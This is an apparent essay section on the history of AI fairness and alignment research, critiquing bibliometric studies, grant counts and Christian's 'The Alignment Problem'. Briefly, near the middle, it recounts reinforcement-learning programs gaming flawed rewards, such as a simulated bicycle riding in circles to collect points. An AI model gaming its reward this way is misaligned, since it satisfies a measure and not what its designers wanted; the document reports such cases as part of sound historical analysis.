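The community explanation emphasises people more than machines. Ahmed and colleagues observe that members kept their influence by spreading through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Paul Christiano, for example, wrote about the problem on his own blog, co-wrote "Concrete Problems" while at Berkeley, and then went to OpenAI, where he worked on training AI systems with human feedback. This explanation would have strong support if many early safety researchers at the companies had been active on the forums first. Comparing a list of early hires with the forums' archives would show whether they had. The community's distance from universities may also have made it easier to move to companies, since people who had never depended on academic journals gave up little by leaving academia.

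According to the ideological explanation, the companies and the safety researchers wanted the same thing from the beginning, so alignment did not move into the companies from elsewhere. Gleiberman describes alignment and the effort to make AI more powerful as a "good cop/bad cop routine" with one goal. She cites the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, granted OpenAI in 2017, and says that leading effective altruists joined the company's board and research team. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off a race to build larger models. The grant came more than a year after OpenAI's founding, so it cannot explain why the company was founded, though it may have affected who worked there. Court records and reported books on the laboratories are more direct evidence of what the founders wanted.

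Gleiberman also follows the career of Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who received safety funding and co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers. His career shows how easily one person can do both safety-funded research and commercial robotics, though it isn't evidence that the safety money paid for the robots.

MIRI's history suggests that the idea, the community and the ideology were not enough to bring people into the companies. MIRI had the idea before any of the companies did, and its staff belonged to the same community and had the same transhumanist background, yet it stayed outside. From 2013 to 2018 it worked on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 it added some engineering because its leaders feared that advanced AI might arrive soon. By 2020, according to MIRI, they had concluded that neither approach was likely to succeed in time. Unlike the companies, MIRI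 did not want to build large neural networks, which its researchers thought were too poorly understood to align.

The companies also had a commercial reason to support alignment research, which gets little attention in any of the three explanations. Customers will pay more readily for a model that does what they ask, and GPT-3 did so once researchers had applied alignment techniques to it. This reason became important only around 2020, so it helps explain why companies kept hiring alignment researchers after language models became products, but not why Amodei and his colleagues wrote their paper in 2016.

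## Counting papers, collaborations, grants and events

Histories of fairness and alignment contain many claims that counting can test, such as that alignment was marginal before 2015, that the two communities rarely work together, and that philosophy gave way to experiment. But a count needs a rule for what to include, and people who count AI safety papers have used very different rules.

Social science PhD students chose 200 papers by hand for *What holds AI safety together?* because they wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) by searching two scholarly databases and working outwards from 11 influential papers, then added papers from laboratories and individual researchers for their 2026 comparison of safety with ethics. Roytburg and Miller searched conference proceedings for keywords. A long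 event history of AI safety, posted online in 2026, drew on a search of a preprint server for safety phrases.

| How the compilers chose papers | Papers on AI safety |
|---|---|
| By hand, 2015–2025 | 200 |
| From two databases and 11 influential papers | 383 |
| From those sources plus laboratories and researchers, up to mid-2025 | 1,780 |
| From 12 conference venues, 2020–2025, if they matched only safety keywords | 2,874 |
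| From a preprint server, 2021–2025, by search phrase | 7,672 |

The periods differ, but not by enough to explain a range from 200 to 7,672. The compilers define AI safety research differently, and any percentage or trend they report depends on their definition. Three sets of their claims matter for the history of the field: Roytburg and Miller's about who works with whom, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's about topics, and the event history compiler's about how the field changed.

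### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from four general AI conferences, five venues for language processing, and the specialised conferences FAccT, AIES and SaTML, the last of which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. They chose 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept any paper that matched at least one. When they tested the keywords on 225 papers whose subject they already knew, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. They checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand and mostly agreed with them.

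The model was used only to filter papers, and their labels still came from the keywords. Each paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total matches across both lists, so 1 means "pure" safety, 0 means "pure" ethics, and anything between is mixed. An abstract containing "gender bias", "stereotyping" and "validation" matches two ethics keywords and one safety keyword, so the paper scores one third and counts as mixed, although most people would call it an ethics paper. The safety list also contains "explainability" and the ethics list "transparency", so two papers about the same method could be assigned to opposite communities because of one word.

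Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by combining the scores of their papers. They left out the 78% of authors with only one paper in the corpus and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of these collaborations were between members of the same community. The figure is 73.5% for collaborations that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involve an ethics researcher.

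The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because a tie between the communities counts only once in the total but once against each group.

| | Ties inside | Cross ties | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 277 | 100 | 277 ÷ 377 = 73.5% |
| Ethics researchers | 214 | 100 | 214 ÷ 314 = 68.2% |
| Everyone | 491 | 100 | 491 ÷ 591 = 83.1% |

For every tie between safety and ethics, there are about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics. A typical safety researcher has 26.5% of their ties on the other side, and a typical ethics researcher has 31.8%. Both shares are higher than the 17% a reader might infer from the 83% figure.

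Many collaborations would fall inside one community by chance. The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, or 55% and 45% of the two groups together. If they paired up at random, about 51% of pairs (0.55² + 0.45²) would come from the same group. The gap to explain is therefore from 51% to 83%, about two-thirds of the way from chance to complete separation. Roytburg and Miller made a similar check by shuffling the labels among the authors many times, and random labels almost never gave a figure as high as theirs.

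The treatment of the 2,328 mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, makes this result less conclusive than it seems. The three percentages are consistent only if every tie is inside safety, inside ethics or between the two, with no third category for ties to mixed authors. But Roytburg and Miller cannot simply have dropped them. A pure safety author has only papers that score 1 and a pure ethics author has only papers that score 0, so the two could never have written a paper together. Without the mixed authors, 100% of collaborations would stay inside one community by definition.

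They must therefore have put at least some mixed authors into one of the two groups, by a rule they do not state. This changes the group sizes but hardly affects the chance level. In the example above, safety researchers account for 654 of the 1,182 ends of ties, again 55%, so chance still gives about 51%. The rule does affect what the 83.1% means, because a person who publishes on both subjects counts in only one group. The published version of the paper links to the code and data, so somebody could find the rule and try others.

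The method is also partly circular, because an ethics paper written by two people both links them and pushes their labels towards ethics. This guarantees some agreement between co-authors. Shuffling the labels does not correct for that agreement, because shuffling breaks the connection between each author's label and their papers. A better test would label each pair of authors using only the papers they did not write together.

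Of the authors with more than one paper, 51% are mixed, meaning they have used both vocabularies. If each had drawn two papers at random from the corpus, about 59% would be mixed, and the share would be higher for people with more papers. The real figure is lower, so researchers do specialise, but it is still hard to reconcile with the "deeply insular structure" that Roytburg and Miller describe. Some of the mixed authors may be specialists who were counted as mixed because of a stray keyword.

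Their other findings are weaker. They report that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, and take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the division between safety and ethics. In the abstract, they also attribute the bridging to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.

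When Roytburg and Miller remove the 100 best-connected authors, the share of shortest paths that run through the top 1% drops to zero. The top 1% is 46 of 4,564 people, all of them among those removed, so no path can run through them. The same happens with shuffled labels. Other routes between the communities remain, most of them through the rest of the top 5%. Leclerc therefore goes too far in *Closing the Gap*, a newsletter article, in writing that removing the top 1% of bridge authors makes the connectivity between the communities drop to zero.

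Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, they compare the 16.9% for mixed pairs with 19.3%, the average of the other two columns, and conclude that the divide hinders collaboration. But two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. This may mean that ethics research consists of many small groups that seldom work together, which would be a different problem from a split between ethics and safety. At seven steps, mixed pairs differ from the average by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

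The corpus leaves out journals, preprints, company reports and everything before 2020, so a person who wrote only for the Alignment Forum does not appear. Co-authorship counts also omit links between people who read and cite each other's work without collaborating. The number of papers falls from 1,871 in 2024 to 1,275 in 2025 only because the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet available.

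On this evidence, safety and ethics researchers work together less than they would by chance, though the circular labels make it hard to say how much less. The study does not support its introduction's claim that the schism is growing, because Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one network and so cannot compare earlier and later gaps.

### What the papers are about

People can study the same problem without meeting, so a count of topics may give a different picture. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics corpus contains everything AIES and FAccT had published since 2018, except talks and workshop proposals. Of the safety papers, 383 came from their earlier collection, and most of the other 1,397 came from a list of 35 laboratories and research groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore selected ethics papers by where they appeared,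 and most safety papers by who wrote them and by their own judgment of whether a paper was about safety.

They had a good reason for this, since safety has no conference equivalent to FAccT, but it makes the two sides hard to compare. The list of laboratories includes Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, which publish a great deal of ordinary machine learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh meant to exclude papers that were not about safety, but some remained. For example, they cite "Consistency Models", a paper about a faster way to generate images, as work on malicious deepfakes. Their finding that safety papers concentrate on technical capabilities and reinforcement learning (training by reward) may partly reflect what large laboratories publish.

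They also excluded safety papers about a single application, such as electrical grids, following a rule from *AI Safety for Everyone*. They did not apply this rule to the ethics papers, so a study of bias in one hospital's software could stay in. One of their main conclusions is that ethics researchers deal with tangible harms and safety researchers with anticipated ones. Removing concrete applications from only the safety papers will exaggerate this contrast, even if the contrast is real.

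The researchers first used topic modelling, in which a program groups documents with similar wording, to get ideas for categories. For the final counts, they wrote lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks, and one of them read the title and abstract of each of the 3,550 papers and gave it up to three categories. The annotator first used only the list for the paper's own field, then used both lists. Only the second method can show overlap, because the first never allows an ethics paper to receive a safety category.

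The annotator saw the papers in random order, a sensible precaution. But with only one annotator, nobody can tell how often another careful reader would have chosen different labels. The table gives some of the counts from the first labelling method.

| Risk in the ethics corpus | Papers | Risk in the safety corpus | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 | Robots and other physical systems | 154 |
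| Lack of suitable fairness measures | 319 | Brittle internal representations | 127 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 | Poor performance | 114 |
| Lower wages and lost jobs | 15 | New or more effective cyberattacks | 40 |
| Energy use and carbon emissions | 14 | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Jailbreaking and cyberattacks | 7 | Political destabilisation and coups | 20 |

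Nearly half of the ethics papers concern bias in automated decisions, which fits the field's reputation. The safety papers fit their field's reputation less well, since much of the "AI safety" work in this corpus is fairly ordinary engineering. Weapons and coups, which come up often in public argument about AI safety, each account for about 1% of the safety papers, far less than robots do. Other catastrophic concerns, such as machines that seek power as a means to their goals, have their own categories, so these low shares do not show that safety researchers ignore catastrophe.

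Laufer and colleagues applied the accountability label to 26% of FAccT papers, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned "liability and accountability gaps" to 9% of papers from FAccT and AIES together. This does not necessarily mean that interest has fallen, because the studies used different criteria. Laufer and colleagues asked whether accountability was a topic of the paper, and included professional codes and standards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper up to three risks, and accountability had to be one of them.

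Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that AI safety and AI ethics both study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They also found five areas in which the fields share methods, such as learning what people value. Ethics researchers use participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to design or assess it, but safety researchers rarely do. Of the two groups, only safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of language models.

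Papers in the same category can have different purposes, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise. In ethics, an explanation may help a person refused a loan to challenge the decision, while in safety it may help an engineer find a fault inside a network before anyone uses it. Papers on either task count as work on explanation, but a method that succeeds at one could be useless for the other. The overlap is best taken as a list of topics the two fields might usefully discuss.

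They also measured how close the two corpora were in each year, using a program that turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The corpora have been growing closer, and the safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper more than the other way round. Safety researchers may be taking up the concerns of ethics, but both fields have also started writing about language models, which would make their abstracts more alike whatever their concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest another possibility, that researchers now use AI tools that make everyone's prose sound the same.

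A third corpus, made up of ordinary machine learning papers, would help to separate these explanations. If those papers have also moved closer to ethics, the cause is probably something that affected all of machine learning. The most recent year needs particular care, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give 9 July 2025 as the cut-off for both corpora but cite several ethics papers from October 2025 as examples.

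Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's corpus leaves out blog posts, journals of law and philosophy, and work called "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research. They call this work a natural candidate for bridging the two fields, but found it unclear how it differed from existing safety research. By leaving it out, they may have missed some of the overlap they sought. Roytburg and Miller had a similar difficulty with their mixed authors, because dividing the literature in two makes the papers and people in the middle hard to classify.

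### Events and grants

Neither of those studies has much on the years before 2018, when alignment took shape. The event history posted in 2026 covers 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler recorded 323 events, including foundings, publications, grants and laws, and gave a source for each. The events involve 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions. The compiler relied largely on announcements and official documents for recent events, and more on retrospectives for early ones.

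The share of events classed as "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety rose to about 60%. "Foundations and strategy" covers the philosophy of long-term risk, forecasting and the mathematics of ideal agents. The shift fits the familiar account of a philosophical subject that became an experimental one.

The first percentage, however, comes from nine events, six of which concerned foundations and strategy. If the compiler had found three more technical papers from those years, the share would have been 50%. The second percentage, 6%, is about five of 82 events.

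| | 2005–2013 | 2024–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All events counted | 9 | 82 |
| Foundations and strategy | 6 | about 5 |
| Share | 67% | 6% |
| Foundations and strategy, events per year | 0.7 | 2 |

So the total number of foundational events barely changed, while the number per year tripled. Their share fell because the compiler recorded many more events of other kinds. The tripling may not be real either, since the compiler warns that the counts depend on how much they collected and that they searched the recent years much more thoroughly. The broad shift towards experiment probably happened, as the accounts of MIRI and the company laboratories suggest, but these percentages are poor evidence of its size.

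The table lists no publications before 2013, and all five events up to 2012 are foundings of organisations. It omits Omohundro's 2008 argument about machines' reasons to survive and Bostrom's 2012 publication of the orthogonality thesis. Adding both would raise the early share of foundational work to 8 out of 11, or 73%, so the omission does not create the downward trend. But it gives the impression that people founded organisations before they began writing.

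Other collections suggest that much is missing. AI Watch, a database of people and organisations connected with AI safety, lists 899 jobs and other positions that began between 2005 and 2012. Its compilers have not classified most of them by subject, so many may have had little to do with safety, but 899 is still a large number compared with five events. The event history also begins five years after the Singularity Institute was founded. It dates the institute from 2005, when the compiler thinks the institute turned to AI risk, although *Creating Friendly AI* had come out in 2001.

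The compiler also misses early funding, putting grants at about zero in the first era and leaving Peter Thiel out of the list of funders. Thiel was matching donations to the Singularity Institute in 2006, and the *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2015 as apparently the last year he donated to the area. The sums were small by later standards, but they could matter a great deal to an organisation with a handful of staff.

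For later years, the compiler lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million. Only $1.04 million of this went to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, although the number of preprints on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The compiler calculates that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its funding would produce at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

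The most likely explanation is that much of the funding doesn't come from grants. Much of the best-known work on interpretability came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which pay their own researchers. Their papers add to the measure of attention to the field, but their spending on salaries and computers does not appear in any list of grants.

Counting investment has a similar effect. The compiler separately lists $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Adding this to the grants would multiply the money for interpretability by 49 and lower the figure of 37 to about 0.8, meaning that interpretability would receive slightly less attention than expected from its funding. It was reasonable to keep the lists separate, because investors expect a return and donors do not. But either source can pay researchers, so a claim that a subject lacks money should take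 both into account.

The compiler also reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Over the whole period, the list attributes about $415 million to philanthropists and about $339 million to governments, so the claim can only be about recent years. Several government entries are announced budgets, some for four or five years ahead, while many philanthropic entries are grants already paid. Announced and paid amounts can differ widely. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million at its launch, but the compiler could trace only $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety. Some governments may also spend less than they promised.

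A single grant can also produce what looks like a trend. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose more than sixfold, from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was the grant to OpenAI. Without it, spending would have doubled.

The compiler acknowledges most of these limits, saying that preprint counts are only a rough substitute for proper bibliographic data, that the suggested causes are their own interpretation, and that different kinds of money should not be added together. They also found that the single-word search term "interpretability" brought in so many general machine learning papers that dropping it cut the count severalfold. The number of papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but largely because companies had adopted the technique for their products. Many of the people who wrote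 those papers may not have thought of their work as safety research.

### Checks for any such chart

A reader can find many of these problems without the original data. The checks below use the network of 200 safety papers in *What holds AI safety together?* as an example. *What holds AI safety together?* reports that universities connect the field, that the big laboratories have few outside ties, and that people who have had more than one affiliation provide many of the links. The PhD students who made the network published it partly to ask for corrections.

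1. Look for something that the selection rule should have caught. One commenter pointed out that MATS, a single training programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. A corpus of 200 cannot contain many of those and much else. The PhD students had drawn on reading lists and on searches for prominent researchers, so the network favours people who were already well known.

2. Find out what each label records. The network assigns authors to the institutions printed on their papers. A graduate student who spends a summer at a non-profit may still give a university as their address, which would make universities look more central than they were. The PhD students accepted that this could have happened and said they would check.

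3. See whether the numbers can all be true. Fewer than 10% of the 1,815 authors have several affiliations, which is at most 181 people. They are also said to make up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for connecting others. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454, and 60% of that is 272, which is more than 181. Both statements can hold only if most authors score zero, so that about 300 people at most are above the line.

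4. Ask how much of the result would appear if nothing interesting were going on. An author with one paper in the corpus always scores zero for connecting others, because all of their co-authors are already linked to each other. Such an author also has no second paper on which to show a new affiliation. People with several papers will therefore tend to have both more affiliations and higher scores, even if changing jobs does nothing to bring groups together. Comparing only authors with the same number of papers would remove much of this effect.

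5. Check whether a claim about change compares like with like. This network puts 2015 to 2025 together, so it cannot show whether the laboratories became more insular or always were. That would take two networks, one early and one late, with papers chosen by the same rule. If the early one contained only a few dozen papers, a handful of additions could reverse the answer.

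## Deciding whether fairness and alignment have one history or two

Fairness and alignment research grew for different reasons, but a historian can still treat them as one history. Co-authorship counts are not enough to decide between one history and two. Even if 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, that figure covers only 2020 to 2025, and people who rarely write together may still have worked on the same problem all along.

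### Christian's joint history

The best-known joint account is Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book for general readers. Christian uses the title phrase for cases where machine-learning systems do not do what people want or expect, including both biased résumé screening and possible threats to human existence.

The first part of *The Alignment Problem* covers failures that had already happened. Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter on alignment, lists them in his review of the same title: software that labelled people as gorillas, a game-playing program with a faulty reward, gender bias in language models, face recognition that failed on minorities, the dispute over COMPAS, and a medical program that misjudged pneumonia patients. The second part follows reinforcement learning through psychology and neuroscience. The third covers machines that must learn goals people can't fully state.

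This order moves from fairness to safety, which may mislead a reader into seeing biased software as the first stage of a problem that later grows into superintelligence. Yudkowsky was already working on how to make a superintelligence benevolent by 2001, 13 years before the first FAT/ML workshop.

The pneumonia case is the best evidence that fairness and alignment share a common problem. A program learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk, and recommended treating them as outpatients. The pattern was real, but only because doctors considered these patients to be in such danger that they often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the program would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The error didn't come from prejudice against asthmatics, and the program was far too simple to pose a risk of seizing power, so the case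 doesn't clearly belong to either field.

A Danish group had a similar failure in the 1990s with a program that rode a simulated bicycle. They gave it points for moving towards its destination but deducted none for moving away from it, so it rode in circles. In both cases, a measure that seemed to indicate success stopped doing so once a program acted on it. In his introduction, quoted in the study guide SuperSummary, Christian asks how to ensure that models "capture our norms and values, understand what we mean or intend" and do what we want.

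Christian held this view before doing most of the research. In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, a 2021 podcast interview, he said he had begun with a "hunch" that technical safety and fairness, accountability and transparency were the same project. About half the people he talked to agreed. One was Dario Amodei, who told him that people underestimated how closely the technical problems were related. Amodei worked on safety, so his agreement is little evidence of how fairness researchers saw the matter. Christian, who is not an impartial judge, thought his view had aged well.

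"What we want" is ambiguous because people want different things. Christian described how social media companies used to send whatever notification a person was most likely to tap, until some people turned notifications off. Facebook moved to reinforcement learning, which also accounts for the taps Facebook would lose later by annoying someone. The system now serves Facebook better, but Christian compared its users to the Atari games that the same method had learned to play. Whether the system is misaligned depends on whose wishes count, Facebook's or its users'.

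Christian also said he sees the world's largest problems as essentially alignment problems. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that people have long known that the pursuit of profit damages the climate, and that the damage continues because some groups benefit. Christian thought this objection was fair. It applies equally to Prudential, which knew what it was doing when it cut Black customers' benefits in 1881. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on people with conflicting preferences, but he left it out because the book was already about 18 months late. Much of what fairness researchers argue about would have belonged in that chapter.

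### What each community saw in the book

Readers from both communities praised Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, though often for different parts. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, presents it as a chronicle of technical AI safety and names 16 CHAI researchers whose work appears in it. Christian was a longstanding participant in the centre. Cathy O'Neil praised the book's survey of the "AI fairness" community, but her comment is an endorsement on Christian's website, so it would be expected to be favourable.

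Some safety-minded readers were initially suspicious of Christian's book. Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), a blog review, began with doubts about the book's focus on present systems, because the reviewer thought most writers with that focus miss the scale of a possible catastrophe. The book won the reviewer over by leading readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are a small part of a much larger problem. In a second review, *Book review* on the Alignment Forum, the writer expected vague abstract arguments and was pleased to find ideas that had passed practical tests. Shah enjoyed the intellectual history but wrote that the last part goes "much more deeply into the alignment problem", whereas Christian considers the whole book to be about that problem.

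Nature's *AI — the people and places that make, use and manage it* (2021) reviewed the book alongside Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a study of the technology's political and environmental costs, and called their visions complementary. Oddly, given that the book is largely about technical fixes, the review concluded that responsible AI "is not about technology. It is about us", and that education and social change would achieve more than such fixes.

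This reception shows that a joint history can please both communities, but not that both accepted its main claim. A fairness researcher could admire the pages on COMPAS without believing that COMPAS and an uncontrollable machine pose the same problem. Ezra Klein also praised the book in *If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?* (The New York Times, 2021). He traced the term "alignment problem" to economics, where it described systems and incentives that fail to do what people intended, so on his account the idea came from neither community.

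### A definition that would join them

Philosophers have also argued for treating the subjects together. One argument starts from the long-standing fear that technology in general could lock in particular values and forms of authority. If designers are partly responsible for that, they are responsible whether they build a loan-scoring program or a superintelligence.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue from the meaning of "AI safety". They compare three definitions:

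- Under the **Safety Conception**, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- Under the **Catastrophic Conception**, it must mainly concern catastrophic harm from future systems.
- Under the **Engineering Conception**, it must use the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers often endorse the Safety Conception but speak and act as if the Catastrophic or Engineering Conception were correct. They judge the three definitions by two tests: whether each explains why the field's typical projects belong together, and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first test because much of the field's central work, such as making models resist attacks, concerns present systems as much as future ones. The Engineering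 Conception leaves out philosophical work on whether machines would seek power. They therefore prefer the Safety Conception. They conclude that work on social and catastrophic harms should appear in the same venues, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is stronger on the first test than on the second. To compare how much harm each definition would prevent, they imagine a community that chooses projects purely by how much harm they are likely to reduce. Such a community would do well almost by definition. Real funders have to guess which projects will help, and specialists in one kind of harm might guess better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority by saying that work on them would keep its priority if it deserved it, but would no longer get it automatically.

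Even this broad definition has omissions that are important to a historian. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that accountability proposals mainly seek justice for people AI has harmed, which is a different goal from reducing harm. They also place many questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety. A history based on their definition would include biased face recognition, but might omit the family that wants an official to explain why it must repay its benefits.

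### The case for separate histories

The two-history account starts with people and institutions. Hardt and Barocas started the FAT/ML workshops, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much to found the study of AI risk. The two groups used different venues and had mostly different funders.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, identify another difference, this one in values. AI safety has mostly tried to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to people who already carry more than their share of society's burdens. Bristow and colleagues think the deeper disagreement is probably about facts, because safety researchers expect that people will eventually build machines they cannot control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future.

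They also warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Both sides doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, support many of the same policies, and worry that today's design flaws will be hard to reverse. Bo and colleagues also make the separation less clear by tracing both fields to technology ethics, social studies of science and safety engineering, before giving each its own more recent origins. A historian could use that account to support one history or two, depending on how far back it begins.

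### When the communities parted

Saying that the fairness and alignment communities parted assumes that they were once together, and there is little sign of that. Even Christian, the main source for the view that they were united, told 80,000 Hours that in 2016 he saw the two "really colliding", which implies that they had been separate until then.

Fairness and alignment could have merged in 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents broadly enough to include a face-classifying program that fails on darker-skinned women. But in 2021, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine learning safety research with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", which roughly means catastrophic ones.

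Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic definition of "AI safety" is as old as the phrase, and give MIRI as an example. Broad and narrow definitions probably existed side by side, so two papers are not enough to show that the field narrowed between 2016 and 2021. Christian's interviewees were divided over how fairness and alignment are related, which suggests that people disagreed about this before 2020, though he was recalling conversations from several years.

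The public quarrel is easier to date. Bristow and colleagues write that the pause letter of March 2023, which drew over 30,000 signatures, exposed tensions that were already several years old.

Critics in AI ethics objected that talk of extinction took money, students and regulators' attention away from existing harms. Some also used the TESCREAL argument to attack the ideology behind that talk. Safety researchers complained that their critics used ridicule instead of arguments, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". They also compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

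Weidinger and colleagues saw the opposite trend in the same year, 2023. They wrote, in a passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, that ethics and safety had been distinct communities but that generative AI was "forcing a collapse of these epistemological silos". Both observations may be right, because public figures could quarrel over what governments should do while engineers dealt with both kinds of harm in one model.

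The most plausible explanation for the timing of the hostility is that fairness and alignment researchers had more to compete for by 2023, since ministers and newspapers had begun to pay attention. Their disagreement about facts was older, but it had mattered less. A historian could test this by counting how often each community cited or attacked the other each year from 2015. If competition for attention was the cause, hostility should rise sharply after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, whereas a steady rise from 2015 would point to the older differences.

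### A model that reproduces stereotypes

A language model that associates doctors with men and nurses with women fits into both histories. In the fairness history, it belongs to a series of cases that includes St George's, where a program also learned prejudice from people. In the alignment history, it resembles Wiener's bottle factory, because it does well what its makers trained it to do, which is predict text, but that is not quite what they wanted.

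The joint account better explains the cause of harmful outputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs for the same reason, since both reflect the text the models learned from. Developers can filter that text to remove either one. Separate histories would wrongly suggest that two communities had discovered two different faults.

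The joint account has more difficulty with the remedy. Christian describes how to remove gender from a network's word associations, and Bayesian Investor recounts the messy results. One corrected system treated "grandmothered in" as being as suitable as "grandfathered in". The word "rabbi" was harder, because whether it implies a man depends on the congregation, for example whether it is Orthodox or Reform. Few people think a chatbot should explain bomb-making, but reasonable people disagree about "rabbi". Somebody has to decide, and the question of who decides and who can object comes from the history of fairness and accountability.

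Neither resemblance shows where the engineers got their methods, so a historian would need to see whose papers they cited when they set out to fix the model.

### How present wishes shape the past

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people respond to the tension between AI ethics and AI safety.

| Mode | What people do | Possible benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try mainly to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions and who decides what counts as serious work | Personal attacks drive away newcomers and people with mixed views |
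| Disengagement | Avoid comparing the two agendas | Less friction for a while | Caricatures survive because nobody examines them |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share venues but divide the work | Both groups stay visible and can form coalitions | Problems that involve both fields get lost, and each field rediscovers the other's ideas |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and work together on chosen problems | Joint research and standards | Some conflicts may allow no compromise |

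Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend bridging the two groups by working on shared problems instead of trying to merge their communities or philosophies. They acknowledge that they may understate the usefulness of confrontation where a compromise would weaken regulation. They also admit that money and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation, but leave both outside their study. Their recommendation is therefore based on an overlap in topics, without an explanation of why the groups came into conflict.

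Historians can adopt these modes too. The TESCREAL argument is a confrontational history. Burden et al. cover alignment alone, which may be disengagement or just a sensible limit on a chapter. Christian wrote a bridging history, and his wish to bring the subjects together influenced which cases he paired. He recalls that ProPublica's COMPAS investigation and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in the same summer. The shared timing looks like the start of a movement in a joint history and like a coincidence in separate ones.

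People who favor a single history would still write different ones, depending on what they think unites the two subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether bias today and a future loss of control could both be points on one scale of unequal power and lost human agency. The table compares that idea with the two earlier proposals, using cases from the histories of both fields.

| What would unite the subjects | A case it includes easily | A case it has trouble including |
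|---|---|---|
| Machines that do not do what people want (Christian) | The bicycle program that rode in circles | Prudential's deliberate penalty for Black customers |
| Harm from AI systems (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Face recognition that fails on darker-skinned women | A claimant's right to an explanation |
| Unequal power and lost human agency (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) | Risk scores that help to decide who goes to jail | The bicycle program |

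A historian who wants to write a joint account should say which of these links it follows, since each one changes which earlier work belongs in the history. On present evidence, the communities themselves need separate histories up to about 2016. After that, an account of their contacts and disputes has to include both.

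## Checking the sources and what they leave out

Historians will use much the same evidence whether they treat fairness and alignment as one history or two. The evidence consists of papers, forum posts, interviews, announcements, private messages that a court made public, and books by journalists.

| Source | What it shows well | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | What people argued, and by what date | They seldom give the real reason for choosing a subject |
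| Forum posts and mailing lists | What people thought before they settled on a position | Writers can edit or delete posts, and critics can pick out the worst one |
| Interviews | Motives and private events | People forget, and some refuse to talk |
| Company announcements | What a company wanted the public to believe that day | Promises look like facts |
| Messages released in court | What people told each other at the time | Lawyers choose them to win a case |
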